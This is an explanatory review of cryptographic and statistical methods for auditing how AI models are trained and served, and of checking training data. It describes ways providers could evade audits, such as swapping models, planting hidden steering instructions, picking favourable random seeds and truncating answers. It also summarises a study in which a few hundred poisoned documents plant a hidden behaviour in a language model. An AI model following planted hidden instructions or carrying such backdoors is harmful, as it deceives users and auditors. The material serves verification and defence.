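Companies that already trust Nvidia with their data may accept these assumptions, but rival governments probably would not. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that they would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own governments. Cankaya proposes monitoring existing hardware from outside, with simple devices that each side can build for itself.

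### A design for auditing frontier pre-training

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design that combines outside monitoring with cryptographic proofs of randomly chosen parts of the training run. Their example is a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with a training budget of $100 million.

Before training, the company publishes a hash of the training specification, dataset and starting weights, and the auditor commits to a secret seed that will determine which parts to check. At each training step, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six tables of numbers in each layer, about 35 gigabytes in total, and add the roots to a public chain of hashes. After training, the auditor signs the last hash in the chain and only then reveals the seed. The seed stays secret until then because a company that knew it could cheat undetected in the parts that the auditor wouldn't check.

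Devices on the network hash the traffic between machines. An auditor can install its own passive device or, for weaker assurance, use the attestation built into some network cards. The auditor can also count the exchanges on the network to determine how many steps the machines performed, so a company cannot hide extra steps in the same run.

The company produces two kinds of proof. At the start, the auditor picks random records from the committed dataset. The company trains on them for one step and proves that the step followed the secret specification, which connects the published hash to a real computation. Later, for each challenge, the company loads the stored weights for a chosen step and repeats the computation on its GPUs. It then proves that randomly chosen entries are correct and match the roots it published during training.

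These proofs can also enforce limits. To cap total compute, each proof adds the current step's operations to a running total and shows that the total is still below the declared maximum. A run of 100,000 steps with 10²⁰ operations each would end with a total of 10²⁵. The company could also declare limits on other quantities, such as the number of steps or the share of the data that a public filter flags.

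A company might try to exceed a compute limit by training on more data than it declared. If it used twice as much, half of the steps would contain records from outside the committed dataset. Seven random checks would then expose it with probability 1 − 2⁻⁷, or about 99 per cent. If it used 10 per cent more, the auditor would need 49 checks to reach the same probability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that an audit of total compute alone would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

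#### What random checks catch

If a fraction *f* of the entries in a table are wrong, *k* random checks miss all of them with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The design uses *k* = 4,605. For *f* = 1 per cent, the probability of missing the deviation is about 10⁻²⁰. The chance of catching it falls quickly for rarer errors:

| Share of wrong entries | 1,000 checks | 4,605 checks | 46,052 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
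| 1 in 100 | 99.996% | all but about 10⁻²⁰ | practically certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 99% | all but about 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 37% | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.5% |

One matrix in the example has about 34 million entries, so if one in a million is wrong, about 34 are. In Zamir's construction, an error in a single spare channel changed a network's answer, which suggests that so few wrong entries could matter.

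The same formula applies to training steps. If a company cheated in 1 per cent of its training steps, an auditor who checks 1,000 random steps has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of missing it. If the company cheated in only one of 100,000 steps, the auditor has a 1 per cent chance of catching it. It therefore matters how few bad steps can cause a harmful change. In Su and colleagues' benchmark experiment, manipulating 100 of 10,000 steps was enough to change a chosen answer.

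Thorough sampling is also expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof covering a full training step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000, even though it checks only sampled entries. A thousand such proofs would cost about $14 million. The estimate is for a batch of 2,048 tokens, which is much smaller than the batch in a real pre-training step.

The suggested audit would cost only about $326,000, or a third of a per cent of the training budget, but it includes just ten full-step proofs. If a company cheated in 1 per cent of its steps, these proofs would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The audit also includes 10,000 checks of single operations, about 100 of which would fall on the bad steps. These checks would greatly improve the chance of detection if the cheating affected most operations in those steps, but would help much less if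 it affected only one.

Cankaya is more optimistic about sampling, because a government that secretly breaks an agreement has to avoid detection every time. If each violation carries a 1 per cent risk of discovery, a government that commits a thousand will almost certainly be caught. Sampling works well against cheating that needs many repetitions, such as a long undeclared training run, but not against a single decisive change to a model.

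#### Estimates and gaps

The researchers estimate that the design would add 2 to 10 per cent to the company's training cost. Most of this overhead comes from making the computation repeatable, which they measured only on a much smaller model. They estimate that computing the Merkle roots adds 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, assuming an optimised program, but their current version adds up to 3.3 per cent. They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, provided that researchers make progress on 13 open problems.

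Storage limits what an auditor can check afterwards. One copy of the weights takes 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy from each of the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, and keeping one from all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. If the company hasn't kept the weights from a step, it has to reconstruct them from a saved checkpoint, which works only if it has also kept the optimiser's state and everything else that affects the result.

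Hardware faults make the findings harder to interpret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect chips to silently corrupt between 100 and 1,000 results in a run of this size. A single corrupted number looks the same as a deliberate change, so an honest company could fail a check, and a company that cheated could blame its hardware. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

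The base design covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use a small part of their weights for each token. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and traffic between GPUs inside one machine.

zkDL and Kaizen proved training steps, including the backward pass, for networks with 10 million weights, and VeriLoRA did so for LoRA fine-tuning of models with up to 13 billion. The researchers are therefore wrong when they write in one place that nobody has demonstrated a proof of backpropagation for a model with a million weights or more. Elsewhere they make a narrower claim about full language models in native floating-point arithmetic. These systems don't contradict that claim, because none of them proves native floating-point arithmetic.

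### Why regulators and treaty designers want such checks

Some laws already depend on facts about training that outsiders can't verify. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk, and places extra duties on their developers. A US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2023, but the government revoked it in January 2025. According to Ansari, the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical means of checking the figures companies report.

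The problem is greater between states. Baker and colleagues argue that governments may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't tell whether their rivals are doing the same. One rule they consider would require tests, before a model is widely deployed, of whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. To enforce this rule, an inspector would need to know that the company tested the same model it trained and uses. Zero-knowledge proofs are attractive here because military and trade secrets make it hard to hand over the weights and data.

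Feasibility reviews are cautious. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Physical inspection of data centres is rated "currently deployable". Proof-of-training protocols and attestation by AI chips "require R&D", which Ansari defines as plausible but without working prototypes. Prototypes do exist for small models, so the rating fits frontier-scale use against a determined state better than it fits the techniques in general. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature.

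Baker and colleagues similarly expect that states will be able to get around checks based on chips, network devices and sensors until there is substantial further research. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need less preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain.

The reviewers also disagree about what to verify. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start with total compute because it is comparatively easy to check. Cankaya considers totals too coarse to detect secret AI development and wants evidence that identifies each pass of data through a model. According to Ansari, a developer can report every figure correctly and still get around a compute threshold by fine-tuning an existing model, training a new one on a stronger model's outputs, or using more computation when the model answers questions.

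A proof about a declared run also cannot reveal an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues treat finding undeclared runs as a separate task, in which inspectors account for the use of known data centres and intelligence agencies look for hidden ones.

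## Linking an answer to the certified model

A company could prove that it trained one model as declared and then answer its customers' questions with another. The proof of training would still be valid, because its statement covers weights and data but not questions or answers. Anchuri and colleagues mention fairwashing, in which a provider gives users a biased model and shows auditors an unbiased one. The company needs a second proof to show that a particular answer came from the certified weights.

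### One commitment in two proofs

Together, the two proofs state that the company holds weights θ for which three things are true:

- *c* = Com(θ; *r*)
- θ = Train(*S*, *D*, θ₀, seed)
- *y* = Infer(θ, *x*, *s*)

Here *c* is the published commitment, *r* the random string that hides the weights, *x* the full input, *s* the randomness used to choose words, and *y* the answer. The proof of training covers the first two lines, and the proof of inference covers the first and third. The customer checks both proofs and compares the commitments in them. If the commitments are identical and both proofs have knowledge soundness, the company must have used the same weights in both, unless it found two ways to open one commitment. The company makes the proof of training once and can reuse it with every answer.

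*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes such a chain and reports that nobody had yet built a complete one. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) still lists the lack of a complete chain as a gap. The inference systems described below don't close it, since none includes a proof of how its model was trained.

To join existing systems, the company would need a further proof that the commitments in both contain the same weights. VeriLoRA commits to weights with elliptic curves and field elements of about 255 bits, while Sable, an inference prover (Solberg, 2026), uses Merkle trees and a 31-bit field. The same weights therefore have different commitments in each system, so comparing the commitments directly would not show that the weights match.

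Companies also often convert a model to a smaller number format before using it. Solberg's published program turns a 16-bit checkpoint into 8-bit integer weights, and Sable's proofs cover only the integer weights. If the original weights are public, anyone can repeat the conversion. If they are secret, the joined statement needs another line, θ′ = Convert(θ), and the answer has to come from θ′.

### What the model reads besides the question

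Suppose a customer asks a travel assistant for the best hotel in Lisbon, and the company has put a hidden instruction before the question, telling the model to prefer hotels that pay a commission. The certified model follows the instruction. A valid proof shows that the model produced the answer from the instruction and the question together, but a customer who thinks the input *x* is only the question will misread the proof.

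The input has to include everything the model receives: hidden instructions, earlier messages, retrieved documents and the results of tools such as search engines. Many models also generate a long chain of reasoning before the visible answer, and that text is part of the computation even if the customer never sees it.

Sable requires the customer to receive the whole sequence of tokens, and its verifier rejects a proof if the beginning of the sequence is hidden. This doesn't suit companies that keep their instructions secret. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes that the provider commit to its hidden instructions together with the weights and the sampling rule. Each proof then shows, without revealing the instructions, that the model received the committed ones. The customer still can't read them, but an auditor could do so once and confirm that the committed instructions contain nothing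 about commissions.

When a model uses retrieved documents or tool results, a proof of inference shows which text the model received but not whether that text is true. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool results from the guarantee. *VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes that each component of an AI agent supply its own proof, and considers succinct proofs practical for local tools and small models. A calculator could prove its result this way, but proving a computation could not establish whether a web page's claims about a hotel are true.

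### Who picks the random numbers

A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, and the program usually picks the token at random according to them. Suppose "yes" has probability 0.7 and "no" has 0.3. The program draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "yes" if it is below 0.7 and "no" otherwise. A provider who can choose the number could pick 0.9, get "no", and prove that every step was correct. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider can claim to have sampled any token whose probability isn't zero. Over hundreds of tokens, this would let the provider steer the certified model to almost any text.

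One remedy is to always take the most probable token, which needs no randomness. For random sampling, Sable computes a seed from values that the provider can't freely choose:

seed = *H*(*n* ‖ *c* ‖ *H*(*x*) ‖ policy)

The customer picks a fresh random number *n* and sends it with the question. The policy sets the answer's maximum length, the tokens that end it, and the temperature, which controls how often the program picks less probable tokens. The random number for each token is a hash of the seed and the token's position, so each request has only one valid answer.

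The provider can still refuse to answer. If one seed in 20 gives the answer it prefers, the provider could report errors until such a seed comes up, which would take about 20 requests on average. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals. In FlashProve-Next, the provider also contributes a random number, and Song states that the guarantee does not cover attempts to find a favourable one.

The statement also needs a stopping rule. Without one, a provider could shorten "You can take both medicines together, but only at half the dose" to "You can take both medicines together", since every token up to that point is correct. Sable's verifier accepts an answer only if it ends with a stop token or has reached the maximum length.

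### Proving a pass through a transformer

A transformer first replaces each token with a list of numbers. Each layer then normalises the lists, uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, and passes every list through matrix products with a nonlinear function between them. After the last layer, another matrix product gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The prover uses sum-check to prove the matrix products and lookup tables to prove most of the remaining operations.

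Attention uses a function called softmax to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, a simplified version of Sable's method works like this:

1. The prover subtracts each score from the largest, which gives 0, 1 and 2. It shows that no difference is negative and that one is zero, so the score it subtracted from really was the largest.
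2. It looks up *e*⁰, *e*⁻¹ and *e*⁻² in a table that stores them in units of 1/1024, and gets 1024, 377 and 139.
3. It adds these up to 1540 and divides, which gives the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

(Sable leaves the division until after it has multiplied the table values by the numbers they weight and added up the results, so that it divides fewer times.)

Normalisation divides each number in a list by the list's root mean square. For the list 3, 4, the mean square is 12.5 and its root is about 3.54, so the result is 0.85, 1.13. In a model whose lists have 5,120 entries, the sum of squares can take more than 80 million values, too many for a convenient lookup table. Sable looks up only the leading 15 or 16 binary digits and shifts the result to compensate for the remaining digits.

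### Certifying a whole answer at once

A model generates a 500-token answer in 500 passes, because each new token becomes part of the next input. With a 100-token question, proving each pass separately would cover 100 + 101 + … + 599 = 174,750 token positions. Ordinary software avoids this repetition by storing intermediate results for earlier tokens, but if a circuit did the same, the proof would have to cover every read from memory.

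*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids both overheads by certifying the finished sequence. Because attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, a single pass over the question and finished answer gives the same scores at every position as generating the answer one token at a time. Solberg uses the same fact in Sable, where the example would take 599 positions because the model doesn't take the last answer token as input. The prover proves that this single pass was computed correctly and that the scores and the sampling rule select each token of the answer.

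zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. According to Xia and colleagues, that pass covered 2,048 tokens, long enough for a whole 2,000-token answer. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an extrapolation that multiplies the proving time by 2,000, giving 18 days for such an answer. The extrapolation also multiplies the commitment time by 2,000, adding another 23 days, although a provider has to commit to fixed weights only once.

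### From GPT-2 to models with 32 billion weights

zkGPT, from Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, was 185 and 279 times as fast as two earlier systems. It took about 22 seconds to prove one pass through GPT-2, a small model from 2019, over an input that Xia and colleagues infer to be 32 tokens long. Gailly and colleagues classify it as a partial implementation for a single token, and say that zkLLM covered only parts of inference.

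DeepProve proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million weights. A 500-token answer from the Gemma model therefore takes almost six minutes to prove, or nearly eight on the slower of the two machines tested. Checking the proof takes at most 3.7 seconds. Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines. At that rate, proving 500 tokens would take 16 seconds. When Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve on a GPU server, it used up to 260 gigabytes of main memory for a 1,024-token prompt to the small Gemma model, and it failed on a model with 7 billion weights in every configuration they tried.

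*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends the single proof to an agent's whole transcript, including its interactions with tools. Proving a run of a coding assistant took 100 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds.

In November 2026 two systems, FlashProve and Solberg's Sable, handled much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that a response came from it. One purpose is to let users detect a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Solberg gives details of FlashProve's test on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion weights and uses about 16 billion for each token. On one H100, FlashProve processed 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 texts with 1,024 tokens each. The proofs hide the weights and are about 19 megabytes per request.

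That speed is measured in tokens the model reads. By default, a FlashProve proof certifies only one new token, the most probable continuation of the text, so a batch that takes about 220 seconds certifies only 24 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as a shorter reply.

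Sable proves the complete reply, including sampling and stopping. For Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, Sable proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. A sequence of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One A100 | 0.39 seconds |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | CPU server | 0.68 seconds |
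| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | CPU server | 0.69 to 0.94 seconds |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | CPU server | 0.30 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion weights in use per token | One H100 | 0.009 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 0.023 seconds |

The figures for zkLLM, FlashProve and Sable include input tokens, while the zkAgent figure counts only generated tokens. Xia and colleagues also list Attestable, a commercial prover, at 53 tokens a second for a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion weights, but the only proofs they describe are of 8-bit matrix products.

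Proving still takes much more computation than answering. Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with its own software, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Sable's proof for the 4,096 tokens is 135 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Each proof also reveals a few encoded pieces of the weights, so it isn't zero-knowledge, and a customer could reconstruct the entire model after about 19,000 proofs. Solberg therefore recommends the current version only for models with public weights.

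#### The served model has to be the proved one

Both systems produce proofs for an integer version of the model. In Solberg's test on Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version and the usual 16-bit version agreed on the most probable next token at 86.3 per cent of positions. A 500-token answer from the 16-bit version would almost certainly contain tokens that the integer version wouldn't have chosen. The company couldn't prove that answer, so it has to serve the integer version. The loss of quality was small for two newer Qwen3 models, whose integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the 16-bit versions on two standard benchmarks.

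Song's FlashProve-Next is designed to leave the floating-point software unchanged. The provider records the computation while it answers, commits to the record, and later proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct up to normal rounding. By default, the guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation, or half of the tokens, are wrong. At this setting, each of three groups of checks has 105 samples, so a provider that has cheated on half of a group passes with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Because the samples come from a hash, Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts to find samples that pass, which raises the probability to about 2⁻⁴¹.

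These settings are suited to detecting a cheaper model, which makes nearly all the computation wrong. They offer little protection against a provider that changes three decisive words. Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent increases the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and requires 6.6 times as much work to prove. Even with only 153 samples and an external seed, proving a response from a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

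### Statistical checks

Anchuri and colleagues reduce the provider's proving work from minutes to milliseconds by having the customer check only a few paths through the network. The provider commits to all the activations, the intermediate numbers it computed for an answer. The customer picks a random output and checks that it follows from the committed weights and the activations that feed into it. The customer then picks one of those activations at random and repeats the check, continuing back to the input. Checking isolated activations worked badly in their experiments because two different models often disagree only in late layers.

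This method detects a provider that uses a model with substantially different behaviour. The security argument assumes that such a provider submits the other model's activations. A provider could instead try to construct false activations that fit the certified model's weights. Several such strategies failed in tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, but Anchuri and colleagues have no proof that all of them fail. The method also reveals activations and some weights. It could still connect an answer to a proof of training if the customer checks the paths against the weights in the training proof's commitment.

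*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes auditing a small share of requests. The provider stores and commits to a few values from every request, and auditors demand a verified computation only for the requests they select. They then measure how far the provider's next-token scores are from the verified ones. This can expose a substituted model, heavy compression of the weights, or billing for more tokens than the model produced. The work done for every request reduced throughput by less than 1 per cent. The audited computation ran in a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor and was hundreds of times slower than normal inference. The method is also meant to work without trusted hardware.

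Auditing a sample of requests assumes that the provider cheats to save money and so has to cheat often. A single deviation usually goes undetected, as with sampled training steps. If auditors check one request in a thousand, a provider that falsifies one answer has a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding an audit.

With *TOPLOC*, the provider records compact fingerprints of the activations while the model generates text. Another provider can check them with a fraction of the original computation and detect changes to the model or the prompt. Song objects that the checker needs the weights, the full text and the sampling seed, which customers of a closed model never have. A cheater could also have a small model write the answer and then run the promised model over the finished text, which takes less computation than generating the text with the promised model. The activations would be genuine,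 so a fingerprint alone would not reveal the substitution, and the checker would also have to test whether the promised model would have chosen those tokens.

Pal and colleagues put the test inside the prompt. They assume the customer encrypts the prompt and the provider computes on it without being able to read it. The customer inserts three extra tokens at random positions, in a way that doesn't affect the answer, and compares the model's scores for them with a list prepared by a trusted party. Honest runs on different batch sizes differed by at most 10.9 on their distance measure, while a single step of fine-tuning changed the scores by at least 471. The test is therefore very sensitive to changes in the model, but it can miss a provider that skips part of the prompt. With 97 real tokens and three test tokens, a provider that leaves out one token at random passes 97 per cent of the time.

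## What can be proved about the training data

A customer with both proofs knows that an answer came from a model trained on a committed dataset. But a commitment to stolen, biased or invented records is as valid as any other. To establish anything about the quality of the data, somebody has to make a more specific claim, and a proof covers some claims better than others. Suppose a company trains a medical model on patient records:

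| Claim | What a proof can establish | What depends on other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset contains certain records | The committed list contains exactly these bytes | Whether the records are accurate |
| Every record came from a hospital that agreed to its use | Each record has a valid signature from an approved key | Whether the hospital had the right to agree, and whether somebody stole its key |
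| A public filter flags at most 1 per cent of the records | The filter gives this result on the committed data | Whether the filter recognises what matters |
| The records are a fair sample of the country's patients | A public random value selected the records from a committed list | Whether the list represents the country's patients |

The middle column contains relations between committed values, like the training relation. The right-hand column contains facts about the world that no computation on the dataset can determine. Even if the dataset contains a record, training may not have used it.

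### Records inside and outside the dataset

A Merkle proof shows that a record is in a committed list. The owner can also prove that a record is absent by sorting the list before committing to it. For example, if the list is 12, 40, 63, 90, the owner can prove that 57 is absent by showing that 40 and 63 are neighbours. The owner must also prove once that the list is sorted. The absence proof reveals the two neighbouring records, which may be private.

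Zero-knowledge sets, devised by Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Joe Kilian, reveal only whether a given record is in the set. The owner uses a tree so large that every possible fingerprint has its own leaf, but builds only the branches that lead to its records. It places special commitments at the edge of the empty regions and can later extend them down to an empty leaf. It can prove that a record is in the set only if the whole branch consists of ordinary commitments, and in that case it can't also prove that the leaf is empty.

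Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, combines such a set with a proof of training. In its example, a bank suspects that a financial technology company trained a credit model on stolen customer records. Handing the records to an auditor might itself break European data protection law. The bank could test whether the model is suspiciously confident about its customers, but nobody can say how often such a test accuses the innocent without a comparison model trained without those records. The protocol avoids both problems:

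1. The bank commits to its records and publishes the root of the tree.
2. Before training, the company publishes commitments to its own dataset.
3. The company trains the model and proves each step.
4. For every record the company committed to, the bank proves to the auditor that the record is or isn't in the bank's set.

Both parties compute the same fingerprint from the same record, so neither has to show its data to the other. In tests with 4,096 training records, the bank's share ranged from 5 to 100 per cent, and the auditor identified exactly the bank's records each time. These tests confirm completeness but not soundness, because nobody tried to cheat.

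Each membership proof takes about 20 kilobytes. The thesis reports checking times of about 4 to 12 milliseconds per record. For a dataset of a billion documents, the proofs would fill 20 terabytes, and checking them at 5 milliseconds each would take one processor 58 days. The training proofs cover only linear and logistic regression. A step with 256 records of 23 features took about three seconds to prove and half a second to check.

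Sharma identifies a serious gap: nothing ensures that the company uses the same table of data in both proofs. The company commits to the table column by column for the training proof and again row by row for the comparison with the bank's set, so it could train on stolen records and present clean ones for comparison. Sharma suggests a further proof that opens both commitments at the same random position. This position must be a random point of the table's polynomial extension, because checking a random cell would rarely expose a single swapped record.

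The verification algorithm has another weakness, which the thesis doesn't mention. For each step, the company commits to a list of marks, 1 for records in the batch and 0 for the others, but the auditor never checks that the marks are 0 or 1. The company could therefore use other numbers to weight the records as it liked. With 256 marks to choose and only 24 gradient values to match, it could produce almost any gradient. Checking that *b*² = *b* for every mark *b* would prevent this.

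Even a repaired protocol detects only exact copies. If the company adds a year to every customer's age, all the fingerprints change and the bank receives valid proofs that its records are absent. A match doesn't prove theft either, because the bank's commitment shows only that it held the record by a certain date, and the company may have obtained the same record lawfully. A company that did steal data also has little reason to take part unless a regulator or its customers insist.

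### Signatures from the source

A hospital can vouch for its records by adding a digital signature made with its secret key, which anyone can check with the matching public key. The company then proves, without revealing the records, that each one in its committed dataset has a valid signature from an approved key. To save work, the hospital can sign the Merkle root of its whole archive instead of signing each record separately.

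*ZKPROV* (2025) uses signed metadata to tie a language model to an authorised dataset. According to Sharma, this takes less than 3.3 seconds for models with up to 8 billion weights, but doesn't show whether the dataset contains a particular record. *ZKPROV* avoids proving the gradient steps, so a verifier who doubts that the company trained on the authorised data still needs a proof of training.

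Most web pages carry no signature that a company could pass on. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues describe a substitute called an oracle in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). An oracle is a trusted system that fetches data from a named website and certifies where the data came from. For example, it can show that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that it is raining in New York. They think a trustworthy source is often a strong proxy for trustworthy data. That seems reasonable for a weather service, but much less so for a forum where anyone can post.

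Signatures also don't prevent selection. A company could take a hospital's signed archive and keep only the records of patients who recovered, and every remaining signature would be valid. If the hospital signs the root of the complete archive and the number of records in it, the company can prove that it left no records out.

### Audit questions about hidden data

A rights holder may want to know whether a dataset contains anything similar to a work, not just an exact copy. ZkAudit, a system built by Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, can answer such questions. A company commits to its data and weights and proves that it trained the weights on that data. An auditor then sends a function *F*, and the company returns *F*(data, weights) with a proof that it used the committed values. The auditor learns the answer and the model's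 architecture, but not the data or weights.

The tests used image classifiers and a small model that recommends films. The costs are for rented cloud computers:

| Audit question | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does any training image resemble a copyrighted one? | 1,020 photographs of flowers | $108 |
| How are the training records distributed over groups? | The same photographs | $108 |
| Where does a given film rank, to within 5 percentage points? | 600 samples | $0.42 |
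| Where does it rank, to within 1 percentage point? | 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| How would recommendations change after different training? | Two training runs on film ratings | $8,456 |

For the copyright question, the company runs every image through a network that extracts its visual features, and proves that none of these features are close to those of the protected work. This can catch a cropped or recoloured copy that an exact comparison would miss. The answer depends on the chosen network and on the threshold for counting two images as close.

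At about 10 cents per image, the same audit of a billion images would cost about $100 million. A company could presumably extract and commit to the features once, then reuse them for other rights holders. The proof of training is a separate cost, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put at $282 or more for an image classifier within one percentage point of normal accuracy. They ran the full training but only estimated the cost of proving it.

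Each answer reveals something about the data, and an auditor could learn a lot from a long series of harmless-looking questions. Companies can refuse a question, so there has to be prior agreement on which questions are legitimate. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZkAudit does not protect against someone manipulating the data before the company commits to them. A complete audit needs separate evidence that the input data are valid and that the company prepared them correctly.

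### A public filter and a random sample

Running an audit function on every record takes a lot of computation, but a sample is enough for many claims about content. Suppose a company claims that a public classifier, such as a filter for violent text, flags at most 1 per cent of its records. The company commits to the dataset, a public random value then selects some records, and the company proves the classifier's result for each one. About 15,000 records are enough to estimate the flagged share to within one percentage point with 90 per cent confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, which ZkAudit uses for its film rankings. The same sample size is enough whether the dataset has a million records or a trillion.

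Suppose each record is 1,000 tokens long and the filter is a language model with 32 billion weights. At Sable's speed and price, proving 15,000 results would take one GPU about four days and cost about $230. Hiding the records from the auditor would cost more.

The random value that selects the sample has to come from outside the company. Otherwise the company could keep generating values until one gave a favourable sample, as with training seeds. Even if 5 per cent of the records were bad, about one in 170 random samples of 100 records would contain no bad ones.

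#### A few hundred documents among millions

A small share of flagged data is reassuring only if harm depends on the share. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested this for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to give the model a hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a certain percentage of the data. In these experiments, the attack needed nearly the same number of documents in every dataset, although the largest was about 43 times the size of the smallest. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

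Suppose 500 harmful documents are enough and the dataset contains 100 million documents. The harmful share is 0.0005 per cent, so the company's claim about its 1 per cent limit can be true. A sample of 15,000 would have only about a 7 per cent chance of including a harmful document. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor needs to sample about 600,000 documents, and proving the filter's results would cost about $9,400 at the same price. If the dataset grows 43-fold and the number of harmful documents stays the same, the auditor needs about 26 million, which would cost about $400,000.

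Sampling a harmful document also doesn't help if the filter fails to recognise it. If the filter is public, an attacker can test documents against it and plant only those that pass. Proving the filter's results for the entire dataset would remove the sampling error but not this problem. Signatures help by limiting who could have added documents.

### Why nobody can certify a finished sample as random

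Kalai remarked on ACM ByteCast that 010001 is no more random than a row of zeros. This point applies to every certificate of randomness issued after the fact. Suppose a verifier checks a string and a proof, and accepts most strings that a fair coin produces. Then at least one string has a proof that the verifier accepts, and a cheater can submit that string and proof every time without using any randomness.

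Statistical tests can't prove that data was drawn at random. They would reject a million zeros, but a cheater can choose a short seed and use a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches the seed into a long string that no known efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Similarly, two companies could hold identical datasets, one drawn at random and the other picked by hand. Any proof about the data alone would be equally valid for both, because randomness depends on how the companies drew their samples.

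As with training seeds, the remedy is to use outside randomness that is revealed only after the company has committed to its data, so that the company gets only one draw. A company could commit to a pool of 10 billion documents, wait for a public random value, and train on the documents that value selects. A proof can then show that the dataset was drawn fairly from the pool, but not that the pool represents any wider population. For example, a random draw from the records of three city hospitals is still a poor sample of a whole country's patients.

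### When the verifier has samples of its own

A health authority could sample patients itself and compare them with a company's claims. This can take surprisingly few samples. If a source produces a million categories equally often, as claimed, 10,000 samples should contain about 50 pairs that share a category. If it uses only half the categories, there will be about 100 such pairs. The verifier can notice the difference even though it has seen at most 1 per cent of the categories.

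An untrusted prover can extend this to more complicated claims. It commits to a table of each category's share. The verifier tests whether its own samples fit the table, and the prover then supplies a succinct argument that the table has the claimed property, for example that no region contributes more than a tenth of the patients. Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum have developed proof systems for properties of distributions in several papers. *Verifying the Unseen* (2022) covers properties that don't depend on the categories' names, such as how many categories occur. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2025) covers a much wider range, and its proof system is sound against provers with limited computing power.

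The number of samples needed to test whether they fit a given table of *N* categories grows roughly with √*N*. This is practical for regions, age groups or diagnoses, but not for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens, and the square root of that is about 560 billion. The authority could therefore check a dataset's composition by broad categories, but not whether its sentences are typical of what doctors write.

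A user may not need to know whether the training data were a fair sample if the result of training is valid for the user's own data. In 2021, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced interactive proofs for checking whether it is. Ngo and Kim describe one in which the verifier asks the prover to label data points and hides among them some whose labels it already knows.

Ngo and Kim replace the interaction with a published certificate. They consider learning algorithms that repeatedly query the data for an average, such as the average gradient, with each query depending on the previous answers. This dependence risks overfitting to the sample, and for *k* queries the best methods need a sample that grows roughly with √*k*. The certificate lists all the answers, so the user can rerun the algorithm with them to recover the queries, then check every answer against one fresh sample.

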